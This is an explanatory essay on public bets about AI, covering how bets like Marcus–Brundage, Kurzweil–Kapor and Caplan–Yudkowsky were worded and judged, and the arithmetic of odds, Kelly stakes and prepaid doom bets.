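| Convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | How much background reading a proof may require |

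The mathematical task has the clearest test because the mathematician Daniel Litt questioned its original wording. After Litt discussed it with Ernest Davis, who devised the task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and set the pass mark at 20 out of 20 papers. They still haven't decided how many extra pages a proof may rely on.

All ten tasks are formally open, since the panel doesn't have to rule until the end of 2027. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related questions, they put the chance of AI managing the novel task before 2030 at 99% and the proof task at 90%. Models have improved a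 lot since these forecasts.

The game task looks less certain. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models can get better at a complex board game by playing it, and reported that they struggled. The benchmark and the bet both require learning from experience, though the bet involves a video game and requires learning only the basics.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. Even if the panel passes AI on all seven tasks that don't involve a prize, he still needs a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. The bet may therefore depend on the judges' opinion of one piece of work. One reader commented under the announcement that the three prize-calibre tasks go well beyond what he would expect of AGI.

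Marcus and Brundage have given the panel broad discretion. The judges, whom the two men choose by agreement, can consult anyone and take months to decide. They can also count a task as done if it was technically feasible at a modest cost, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This protects Brundage if nobody bothers to build an obituary writer, but the judges may have to decide what a system that was never built could have done. The tasks also can't require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed, and the judges decide how much.

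Giving the judges discretion is reasonable for a bet on something as vague as general intelligence. A precise test of each task would have been easier to apply, but developers could have trained a model to pass it without the broader ability that the two men wanted to bet on. But discretion also means that nobody can work out the winner from the terms alone, so the choice of judges matters almost as much as the choice of tasks.

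### A test with its own protocol

Kapor and Kurzweil also had to rely on human judgment, but they specified how to collect it. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) puts a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or name a member, and these two choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses, and it also fills a seat if either man is no longer available. The growth bet needs a similar fallback for its arbiter.

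The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete against one computer. Each trial goes as follows:

1. Every judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in total. Candidates may lie about their lives.
2. Every judge labels each candidate human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Every judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

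The computer has to pass both the vote and the ranking. A generous judge could call all four candidates human but would still have to compare them in the ranking. A computer ranked 2, 3 and 1 has a median rank of 2, so it can pass the ranking without seeming the most human, as long as two of the foils also have medians of 2 or lower.

These details mattered in 2014, when the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor didn't have to pay, because the event used five-minute conversations and a success rate of 30%. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that Kurzweil himself declined to claim victory. If the two men had only bet on a computer "passing the Turing test", they could have spent years arguing about whether this result counted.

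The rules still leave open how many trials the computer has to pass. A test session consists of at least three trials, but the pass conditions describe a single trial. If the computer passes one and fails two, Kurzweil could claim the money on a literal reading. The committee can presumably fix this when it writes the detailed procedures, but by then everyone will have a good idea of how well computers perform.

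The definition of a human is also awkward. To stop people from using a computer's help, the rules exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer. A literal reading might exclude most people who have a chatbot on their phone. Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to amend a rule, but only if it is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

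### Seventeen conditions at once

Freddie deBoer tried to avoid arguments about definitions by using only economic indicators. In February 2026 he offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet with seventeen conditions covering the next three years. Besides the limits on unemployment and labour force participation, the conditions included real GDP staying between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, productivity growing by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years, and the richest 1% receiving less than 35% of income.

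Alexander didn't accept. He replied that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years, but that he would make the same bet for 2036 (quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, 2026). The main obstacle was that he and deBoer had not found a disagreement about the next three years. DeBoer saw the longer deadline as a retreat from an extravagant claim, and the two still had no agreement, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview on 18 February. There is no sign that anyone else has taken the three-year bet on deBoer's terms.

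The terms would have caused trouble anyway. One condition was that no "occupational category" of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) would lose half its jobs. The economist Arnold Kling, who gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, thought this condition was rash. He pointed out in *AI and the Economy* that a tiny subcategory might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 without any wider upheaval. On Manifold, traders disagreed about whether "category" meant one of the BLS's few major groups or a narrow occupation such as interpreters and translators. Counting only categories with at least, say, one million jobs would have largely removed the problem.

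DeBoer also wanted to certify the winner on 14 February 2029, the same day the conditions had to hold. The unemployment rate for that month won't come out until March, and income distribution figures take much longer. He could have specified the latest figures available on that date, or waited for later ones, as in the growth bet.

How much the bundling hurts deBoer depends on whether his conditions tend to fail together. With ten conditions that each have a 97% chance of holding, the possibilities are:

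- The failures never coincide: 1 − 10 × 0.03 = 70%
- The conditions are independent: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%
- The failures always coincide: 97%

If seventeen independent conditions are each 97% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 60%, about what Kling and the traders gave deBoer. For ten such conditions to have a 90% chance of all holding, each must be about 99% likely.

DeBoer's conditions are not independent, since an AI boom that pushed GDP over its limit would probably push productivity over its limit too. On a separate Manifold market, traders priced the conditions individually. They gave 71% to the condition on occupational categories, 78% to productivity, 85% each to the top 1%'s income share and employment in five white-collar occupations, and 86% to GDP. If these five were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be 34%, well below the 61% that traders gave to all seventeen.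 Traders apparently expected the conditions to hold or fail together, though prices on small play-money markets aren't always consistent with one another.

Marcus and Brundage avoided some of this by requiring AI to complete only eight of ten tasks. If AI had an independent 80% chance of completing each task, it would have an 11% chance of completing all ten and a 68% chance of completing at least eight. Bettors with several measures in mind can use a rule like this so that one badly worded condition doesn't decide the bet.

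### A checklist before agreeing

- Name the data series or judge that decides, and a replacement in case it is no longer available.
- Write each threshold as a change from a stated starting point, with a worked example.
- Look for ways in which a recession, a war or a new statistical definition could decide the bet without AI.
- State which release of the data counts, how to handle close results and whether revisions matter.
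- Choose the arbiter now, and someone outside the bet who can appoint another.
- If there are several conditions, state whether a side needs all of them, some or only one, and work out the combined probability.
- State who owes whom, how to adjust for inflation, and what happens if someone dies or can't pay.
- Invent five or six strange outcomes and have each person privately write down who wins. Wherever the answers differ, rewrite the terms.

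## Setting the odds and the stakes

Two bettors who have agreed on terms still have to choose odds. Suppose Ana and Ben take up the milestone from the growth bet, a 15% rise in US output per person within a year by the end of 2033. Ana thinks this 40% likely and Ben 5%. As with the wardrobe, any price between their beliefs suits both of them, which here means odds from 1.5:1 to 19:1 against. At the 4:1 that Moll and MacAskill chose, Ana stakes $1 against Ben's $4, and they expect to gain:

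- Ana: 0.4 × $4 − 0.6 × $1 = $1.00
- Ben: 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $4 = $0.75

Ben has to risk four times as much, so he expects only about 19 cents for each dollar he stakes.

### Splitting the difference

If Ana and Ben want equal expected profits, they should set the implied probability halfway between their beliefs, at 22.5%, or odds of about 3.4:1. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) uses this midpoint for a bet between friends. Ana and Ben need to average their probabilities rather than their odds, because halfway between 1.5:1 and 19:1 is 10.25:1, which implies a probability of about 9% and gives Ana almost 90% of the combined expected profit.

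Splitting the difference also rewards lying. If Ana claims to believe 20%, the midpoint drops to 12.5%, and her expected profit on a $1 contract rises from 17.5 to 27.5 cents. Aldous and Bruss call their split-the-difference bet a "gentleman's bet" for this reason.

The blog post *Even Odds* derives a rule that makes honesty pay. In the simplest version, Ana and Ben write down their probabilities and agree on a sum, say $100. Once they know the result, each pays the other $100 times their own Brier score, the squared error of their forecast:

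- Growth happens: Ana owes $36 and Ben owes $90.25, so Ben pays $54.25.
- It doesn't: Ana owes $16 and Ben owes $0.25, so Ana pays $15.75.

These stakes imply a probability of 22.5%, and each expects to gain $12.25. If Ana claims 20%, she gets better odds but a much smaller bet, and her expected gain falls to $8.25. The rule works only if they fix the $100 in advance and don't change the stakes afterwards. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* shows that a liar who can scale the bet back up comes out ahead. The rule's main drawback is that it produces small stakes. One person who tried it in a betting thread reported that two prominent users gave up on it because their bets were much smaller than they had expected.

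If Ana and Ben never talk to each other, a middleman can take part of the profit. Harvey Mudd College's *Risk-Free Betting on Different Beliefs* explains how to do this whenever two people's beliefs differ. The middleman could sell Ana a contract at 30 cents and buy one from Ben at 15. Ana and Ben would each expect to make 10 cents, and the middleman would make 15 cents for certain without knowing anything about economic growth.

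In practice, bettors on growth seem to prefer round numbers. Sanders and Caplan gave Barnett 4:1 on world growth, and Moll gave MacAskill 4:1 on US growth. The two bets have very different thresholds and deadlines, so 4:1 was presumably a convenient figure that everyone found acceptable.

### How much to stake

The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. Suppose a bettor wins b dollars for each dollar staked, believes the chance of winning is p, and stakes a fraction f of their wealth. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets these multiplications compound, so the bettor should maximise the average logarithm:

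p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = p − (1 − p)/b. For the 4:1 bet:

- Ana (b = 4): 0.4 − 0.6/4 = 25% of her wealth
- Ben (b = 0.25): 0.95 − 0.05/0.25 = 75% of his

If Ana is right about the probabilities and keeps finding bets like this one, her wealth will typically grow by about 11% per bet. But if she stakes 60% each time, it will typically shrink by about 6% per bet, even though every bet is in her favour.

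Few people would stake three-quarters of their wealth on a growth statistic, and there are good reasons to stake much less. The Kelly rule maximizes growth over a long series of bets, but someone who waits seven years for each result will make only a handful in a lifetime. By his own estimate, Ben has a 5% chance of losing three-quarters of his wealth, which he might never earn back. Many people are also more averse to large losses than the rule assumes.

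The winner may not get paid either. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo calculated how much of this risk he could accept. He paid €10,000 in 2024 and is due €20,000 in early 2028 if humanity is still around. He wanted a return of at least 5% a year, or about €12,000 in total, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised sum.

Doubt about the terms mostly affects the more confident side. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an ambiguous clause leaves the result to a coin toss. Ben's chance of losing rises from 5% to 9.5%, and his Kelly stake falls to about half his wealth. Ana's stake hardly changes, since a coin toss gives her a slightly better chance of winning than the 40% she estimated.

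Ana and Ben should also ask what the other one knows. If each thinks the other might have a point and moves partway towards the other's belief, their stakes shrink quickly:

| Assumption | Ana's Kelly stake | Ben's Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Each fully trusts their own belief | 25% | 75% |
| 10% chance that a coin toss decides | 26% | 53% |
| Each moves a quarter of the way to the other's belief | 14% | 31% |
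| Each moves halfway | 3% | No bet |

Aldous and Bruss give a mathematical reason for this caution. In their model, two people bet at the midpoint between their probabilities and stake more when they disagree more. If neither leans systematically high or low, a bettor's average gain is proportional to the opponent's mean squared error minus the bettor's own. Two equally accurate forecasters therefore gain nothing from each other on average, however much they disagree. Bettors who expect a profit are assuming that they are more accurate than their opponent. The model leaves out very unlikely events, and Ben's 5% may be close to the point where it stops applying.

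### What the winnings will be worth

These calculations assume a dollar is worth the same to whoever wins, but the side betting on fast growth gets paid only if the world has become much richer. Caplan set the stakes of his bet with Barnett in units of an S&P 500 fund because $2,000 would be "a trivial sum" in 2043 if Barnett was right. The 2026 growth bet adjusts for consumer prices, which preserves what the money can buy, but $40,000 still matters less to someone who has become rich.

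Suppose that, for both Ana and Ben, a dollar after explosive growth is worth half a dollar today. If the growth happens, Ana's $4 prize is worth $2 to her, and Ben's $4 loss costs him the equivalent of $2. If p is the probability of the growth:

- Ana breaks even when 2p = 1 − p, so p = 1/3
- Ben breaks even when 1 − p = 2p, so p = 1/3

The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but Ana and Ben now both break even at a one-third chance. Ana, who puts the chance at 40%, still wants the bet, though her expected gain falls from $1.00 to $0.20, while Ben's rises from $0.75 to $0.85. Someone who put the chance at 30% would want Ben's side, even though that is well above the 20% the odds imply. The odds therefore don't show what either person believes.

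The break-even belief at 4:1 is 1/(1 + 4v), where v is the value of a post-boom dollar in today's dollars:

| Value of a post-boom dollar | Break-even belief at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| $2.00 | 11% |
| $1.00 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 33% |
| $0.25 | 50% |
| $0.10 | 71% |

Half may be too low for the 2026 bet, which can settle when the average American is only 15% richer than at the previous peak. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to how much people consume, an extra dollar would then be worth about 87 cents, and the break-even belief would be 22%. For it to be worth only 50 cents, the winner would have to expect the boom to continue or own shares that had soared. New products might also give rich people more reasons to want money. A contributor to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks that new goods have historically softened the fall in the value of an extra dollar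 without reversing it.

For a donor, the money could even be worth more after a boom. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, and in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* he and Tom Davidson argue for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates research, including AI research. One of their reasons is that charities could use AI to do work they now struggle to hire people for. Another is that investments might first grow 10- to 100-fold, but this doesn't apply to a bet that pays a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum.

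Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that many future donors already own AI shares, so their donations will grow just as fast. A billion dollars might be half of all philanthropic funding this year, but ten billion would be only 1% of the total if donors were giving a trillion a year. This objection is even stronger for a payout from a bet, which wouldn't have grown at all. A commenter under the post quotes Mowshowitz, who argues that by then people will either have lost already or have plenty of funding.

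Two bettors can also value post-boom money differently. If a post-boom dollar is worth $2 to a donor and 50 cents to their opponent, the donor should take the fast side if they think the chance of a boom is above 11%, and the opponent should take the slow side if they think it is below 33%. Both could think a boom is 20% likely and still want to bet against each other.

### "If you believe it, bet on it"

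People who make dramatic claims about AI are often told to put money on them. The slogan for this challenge comes from *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, in which the economist Alex Tabarrok (2012) defended the forecaster Nate Silver after a *New York Times* editor criticised him for offering a bet on his election forecast. Someone who writes that AI "could" transform the economy can't be wrong, but a bet on 15% growth by 2033 names a number and a date that anyone can check, and the bettor must pay if the growth doesn't happen. In *The Silence of the Bets*, on the blog Bet On It, Caplan defends bets as a very good way to discover what people really think.

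The economist Tyler Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas, and suggested that people's investments are their real bets. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that such a tax would fall on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others offer constructive criticism, and that investments cover only a narrow range of questions, all bundled together. Both men have a point. A person can have a useful idea about AI without being able to turn it into a bet, but that is a poor excuse for not betting when the person keeps repeating a precise forecast.

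A public bet can also be an advertisement, so a bettor may accept or offer bad odds for the publicity. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn tells Grilo that the bet's signalling value is important to him. Suppose someone who thinks an event is 5% likely offers $1,000 to $1 against it. They sound 99.9% sure it won't happen, but they expect to lose only about $49. In *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, Caplan concedes that losing at 1000:1 may only prove that the loser was foolish to offer such odds. He puts more weight on a long record of bets.

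Refusals are harder to interpret. When someone asked why people who favour betting don't bet more, Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). Grilo offered an even-odds bet of $10,000, adjusted for inflation, that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028, and was willing to discuss a later date. In the comments on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, he writes that he messaged some prominent people who worry about AI to propose similar bets, without success.

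People who discussed his offer raised objections that even someone who expects AI soon could hold. One expected money to do far less good after superintelligent AI arrived, because most of the important decisions about AI safety would already have been made. At even odds, someone who values a post-AI dollar at ten cents needs to be more than 91% sure of winning. Another thought $10,000 might be too small to justify writing terms and suggested $50,000, but $50,000 was a large part of Grilo's savings. A third thought that anyone who wanted to send a signal should bet with somebody more prominent.

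Well-known people have another reason to decline bets. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado says he is constantly bombarded with challenges to his claims, and he imagines this is exhausting for Cowen, who has more than twenty times as many Twitter followers.

If nearly everyone refuses such challenges, an onlooker can learn a lot from an acceptance but very little from a refusal. Suppose 10% of sincere people and 2% of bluffers accept. An onlooker should then multiply the odds that someone is sincere by five if that person accepts, and by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, if they refuse.

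A challenger can learn more by asking what terms the other person would accept. One blogger gave about 60% odds to an AI boom, with growth well above 10% a year. When a reader challenged him to bet, he offered only to bet that US growth would reach 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. The reader suggested that he was very risk-averse, didn't believe what he was writing, or had left out caveats. The blogger then explained that he put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%, which was consistent with his original forecast because the 60% had no date attached.

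## Betting on a catastrophe that would prevent payment

Suppose Ana bets Ben $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone before 2030. She loses $100 if she is wrong and collects nothing if she is right, because they will both be dead. Longer odds don't help, since she couldn't collect $1 million either. Even someone 99% sure of extinction should turn this bet down, so an onlooker learns nothing about a person's beliefs from a refusal. Play-money markets on extinction have the same flaw, because traders who bet on it correctly can't collect their winnings.

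A prepaid bet pays the pessimist's winnings at the start. Ben gives Ana, the pessimist, $100 now, and she pays him back a larger sum in 2030 if humanity is still around. If the world ends before then, she has had $100 to spend and he never gets it back.

### Double or nothing

Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known prepaid bet in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, unless AI that doesn't share human aims ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then. He also wins if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control, though he couldn't collect. If people still seem to be around and nobody has noticed an AGI, Yudkowsky can't claim that the world has secretly ended and everyone is living in a simulation.

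Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view of his own, so quoting it as his forecast would be a mistake. He explained that in 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He half-jokingly wanted to put Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival.

In 2024 Grilo made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. He transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, and if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn has to pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo can take the money or name an organisation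 to receive it, and he leans towards an animal welfare charity. The repayment clause isn't limited to AI catastrophes, so a nuclear war that killed Colbourn and all his heirs would also cancel the debt.

Colbourn made another bet in 2026, this time with Caplan, who announced it on his blog *Bet On It* on 21 April. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan considers this a much better deal than the 2017 bet because he doubles his money in less than four years. He thinks pessimists should prefer it too, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

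### The break-even probability of doom

All three bets double the optimist's money, but doubling it in thirteen years is very different from doubling it in under four. Say the pessimist repays m dollars for each dollar received, after inflation, at the end of T years. If the optimist could have earned a real return of r a year elsewhere, the dollar would have grown to (1 + r)^T. With a probability of doom p, the expected repayment is (1 − p)m. The two amounts are equal when

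p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / m

Someone who thinks doom less likely than this should want the optimist's side, and someone who thinks it more likely should want the pessimist's. At a real return of 5%:

- Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years: 1 − 1.89/2 ≈ 6%
- Grilo–Colbourn, 3.67 years: 1 − 1.20/2 ≈ 40%

The answer depends heavily on the assumed return, above all for the longest bet:

| Bet | Real interest rate that doubles the money | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% | Break-even at 10% |
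|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky (2017) | 5.5% | 35% | 6% | Below zero |
| Grilo–Colbourn (2024) | 21% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan–Colbourn (2026) | 21% | 46% | 40% | 29% |

Caplan saw the 2017 bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate $100 doubles by 2030 without any bet. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Someone who could earn 5% elsewhere and gave doom by 2030 a 10% chance should have taken Yudkowsky's side in 2017 but Caplan's in 2026.

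Colbourn said there was about a 50% chance that doom would free him from repaying Grilo. Grilo reckoned that this made the bet roughly neutral for Colbourn, since €10,000 minus half of €20,000 is zero. This calculation omits the time value of money. At 5% interest, €10,000 in 2024 is worth about €12,000 in January 2028, while Colbourn's expected repayment is €10,000, so his expected gain is about €2,000.

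Grilo puts the probability of doom close to zero, so for him the break-even figure mainly concerns the risk of default. He needed to expect only 60% of the repayment, so he could accept a 40% chance of getting nothing, for whatever reason. He expected to get 90% of the repayment and put his gain at €8,000 (0.9 × €20,000 − €10,000). Measured against the €12,000 he could have expected from investing the money, the gain is about €6,000.

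The fixed deadlines also make the outcome depend on when a catastrophe happens, not only on whether it does. If AI kills everyone in 2031, Caplan will still have won both of his bets. An older bet avoids this problem. In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, a reader using the name entirelyuseless reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 (adjusted for inflation) if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Yudkowsky doesn't owe anything just because AI is late. If they settled after 25 years, $10 invested at 5% would have grown to about $34, so to break even the reader needed only a 3.4% chance of winning the $1,000.

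### Why not just borrow the money?

In a comment on the 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from an ordinary loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. *Loans are bets on doom* treats the two as equivalent. Someone who receives $100 today and owes $200 in ten years has borrowed at about 7.2% a year, with a single payment at the end. Zach Stein-Perlman used this argument against Colbourn in the comments on Grilo's post. He thought Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later.

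A borrower repays a bank only if the world survives, just like a pessimist who has taken a prepaid bet. If the bank wants L dollars back for each dollar it lends, the expected repayments are (1 − p)L to the bank and (1 − p)m to the optimist. The factor (1 − p) is the same in both, so the loan is cheaper whenever L is less than m. With Stein-Perlman's figures, Colbourn's expected repayments are:

| Probability of doom | Bet | Loan |
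|---|---|---|
| 0% | €20,000 | €15,000 |
| 50% | €10,000 | €7,500 |
| 90% | €2,000 | €1,500 |

The loan costs a quarter less than the bet in every row. Colbourn's probability of doom affects whether he should raise money at all, but not whether he should raise it from Grilo or a bank. An onlooker can therefore infer little about that probability from his choice of the bet, unless he couldn't get the loan.

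The same cancellation applies to the optimist. Shares are also worthless after extinction, so if Ben would otherwise have invested the money until 2028, he should compare (1 − p)m with (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. The bet is better if m is larger than (1 + r)^T, whatever p is. A person who gives doom a 60% chance but would otherwise leave the money in shares should take Grilo's side, provided they trust Colbourn to pay. The 40% break-even figure applies only to someone who would otherwise spend or donate the money now. One of the people who offered to bet against Colbourn under Grilo's post described themselves as concerned about AI.

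Yudkowsky had raised a related problem with Colbourn, which other commenters took up. If Colbourn sets money aside to guarantee the repayment, he can't use it before the world ends, so he might as well donate his own money. Suppose he has €20,000 in investments that will multiply by g by 2028, after inflation, and wants PauseAI to have €10,000 now. If the world survives, he will have:

- After donating his own money: €10,000 × g
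- After taking the bet: €20,000 × g − €20,000

The bet leaves him with more only if g is above 2. If the world ends, he has nothing in either case, so the probability of doom cancels again. Stein-Perlman added that if Colbourn couldn't afford to donate €10,000 in 2024, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn could pay €20,000 in 2028.

Colbourn expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. He said this would require only that one in ten of his start-ups succeed spectacularly, or that cryptocurrency more than double again. That expectation is a reason to borrow and invest, but an optimist about AI with the same portfolio would have the same reason.

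He also replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he has no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose his collateral. Repaying a €10,000 loan after 3.67 years would cost about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, compared with €20,000 plus inflation for the bet. The bet might still be worth the difference to someone who fears losing his collateral in a market fall.

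Colbourn also thought that a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double that sum in 2028. That is a good reason for a pessimist to want money early, but a cheaper loan would also have provided it. The strongest argument for betting instead is publicity. The bet set off a long public discussion and brought several offers of further bets, while a loan against cryptocurrency would have interested nobody. Colbourn said the bet was a win if it got even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he does. One commenter thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief while expecting to lose money on it and make up the loss in publicity. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss.

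### Should pessimists be deep in debt?

Caplan uses the loan argument against pessimists. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks pessimists who took their own view seriously would obviously do so.

A simple model shows when he has a point. In it, a person earns the same amount in each of two four-year periods, can borrow without interest, and values spending by its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If their chance of surviving into the second period is s, they should spend 1/s times as much in the first period as in the second. They should therefore borrow 16 months' pay if s is 50%, and nearly everything they would earn in the second period if s is 1%.

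So someone who gives doom even odds should go moderately into debt, while someone who is nearly certain of it should borrow all they can. *You can't really bet on doom* retells how the psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who gave AI a 99% chance of driving humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the professor avoided the question.

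The same post gives reasons why pessimists live normally. They may be wrong about the date. Someone who expects collapse between 2028 and 2030 loses the bet if it comes in 2032, before the collapse kills them. Spending everything also makes a person look strange, which makes it harder to persuade officials or donors. Apart from medical costs, people don't spend much more freely even after a fatal diagnosis, so living normally is weak evidence of insincerity. A commenter added that someone who gives doom a 95% chance still needs savings for the other 5%.

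Lenders also limit how much anyone can borrow. A bank wants income or collateral, and Colbourn had already found that he couldn't borrow on his wealth alone. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect available information. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AI soon will consume more instead of betting, because a bet ties up their capital until that capital loses its value.

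### Making sure the pessimist pays

A pessimist who acts on their beliefs spends the prepaid money and saves little for a repayment they don't expect to make. One person considering such bets argued that nobody could rationally accept one with him in good faith. He reasoned that a few years of bad reputation would hardly matter to someone who expects to die, and that an altruist might think it better to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe. Colbourn replied that he put the probability of doom at perhaps 60%, and that people burning the commons for short-term gain had created much of the danger. He says he values his public reputation more than the sums he has bet.

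Grilo considered whether Colbourn might keep the €20,000 and use it to reduce AI risk. He thought this unlikely because he expected the world to look about as dangerous at the deadline as it did in 2024. But if AI looks much more dangerous by then, Colbourn will have a stronger reason to keep the money. A reader of the 2017 post made a similar point about Yudkowsky, saying he thought Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his belief in the danger.

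The risk of default matters even more in a long bet. If Caplan could earn a 5% return elsewhere, he would need to be 94% sure that Yudkowsky will pay him in 2030 for the bet to break even. Another reader, Ted Sanders, thought the bet's value depended mostly on whether the two men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. The terms make heirs responsible, but Yudkowsky's heir owes the money only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

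An optimist can demand a larger repayment to make up for the risk of default. If Grilo had put that risk at 30%, he would have needed at least 1.20/0.7, or about 1.7 times his stake, and at 50% he would have needed 2.4 times. But a larger debt is also more tempting to leave unpaid, so beyond some point demanding more doesn't help.

Security would solve this, but it is usually open to Yudkowsky's objection. With escrow, the pessimist has to lock up money they could have spent before the catastrophe, and both sides have to trust whoever holds it. A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays out automatically, needs no trusted person, but the price of the collateral could crash. If the price might halve, the pessimist has to lock up €40,000 to secure €20,000.

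A house is better collateral, since the owner can go on living in it or renting it out. One commenter was willing to bet up to $10,000 if the debt was secured by a building or another asset that is hard to sell. Colbourn had a rental house to offer, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. *Loans are bets on doom* suggests that pessimists who own land look for a mortgage that postpones as much of the repayment as possible. Some smaller lenders still offer such mortgages, and the law already provides a way to secure the debt.

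Colbourn tried another form of agreement in 2025, a conditional gift deed. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025), by a forum user called bruce, describes bruce's $5,000 donation to PauseAI US and Colbourn's separate promise to give $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both amounts are adjusted for inflation, and each is payable if more than a billion people are alive when it falls due. The deed is meant to be easier to enforce than a wager, but bruce isn't a lawyer and warned that enforcement was far from guaranteed.

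Splitting the repayment helps the optimist. If the first payment arrives on time, bruce has recovered more than 60% of the stake within about sixteen months and has some evidence that Colbourn will make the second. The total repayment is only 1.5 times the stake, compared with twice in Grilo's bet, and bruce called the implied odds less favourable. But part of the money comes much earlier, so the real interest rate is about 20% a year, almost the same as in Grilo's bet.

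The threshold of a billion people changes who wins in a partial catastrophe. If AI killed 90% of humanity, about 800 million people would remain. Colbourn would then owe bruce nothing, but he would still owe Caplan $500 under the terms of Caplan's bets.

### Betting on policies and warning signs

Pessimists can avoid the repayment problem by betting on something that happens while people are still around to pay. A policy that would improve the odds of survival is a promising choice, because a pessimist has more use for money if the policy passes.

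For example, say a contract pays $1 if the US bans new AI data centres before 2030, and it costs 20 cents. Both Ana and Ben give the ban a 15% chance. Ana thinks she has an 80% chance of living to use her money if the ban passes and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Ben expects to be fine either way. Counting only money they live to use, their expected profits are:

- Ana buys: 0.15 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.85 × 0.4 × 20 = 2.8 cents
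- Ben sells: 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80 = 5 cents

They can trade even though they agree about the ban, because they disagree about what happens without it. Anyone with an opinion on the politics can take the other side of Ana's trade, whether or not they are an optimist, and she can pay a price that they would consider too high.

But an onlooker can't tell why Ana bought the contract, because someone who doesn't worry about extinction and gives the ban a 25% chance would buy it too. If enough pessimists did what Ana does, the price would also overstate the chance of the ban.

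It is also hard to know when money is most useful. Money for campaigning probably helps a pessimist most when a policy has narrowly passed or failed. After a thorough ban there may be little left to campaign for, and if no policy comes close to passing, the money may not help. Until the bet settles, the stake can't fund the campaign, and it gives anyone who bets against the policy a financial incentive to block it.

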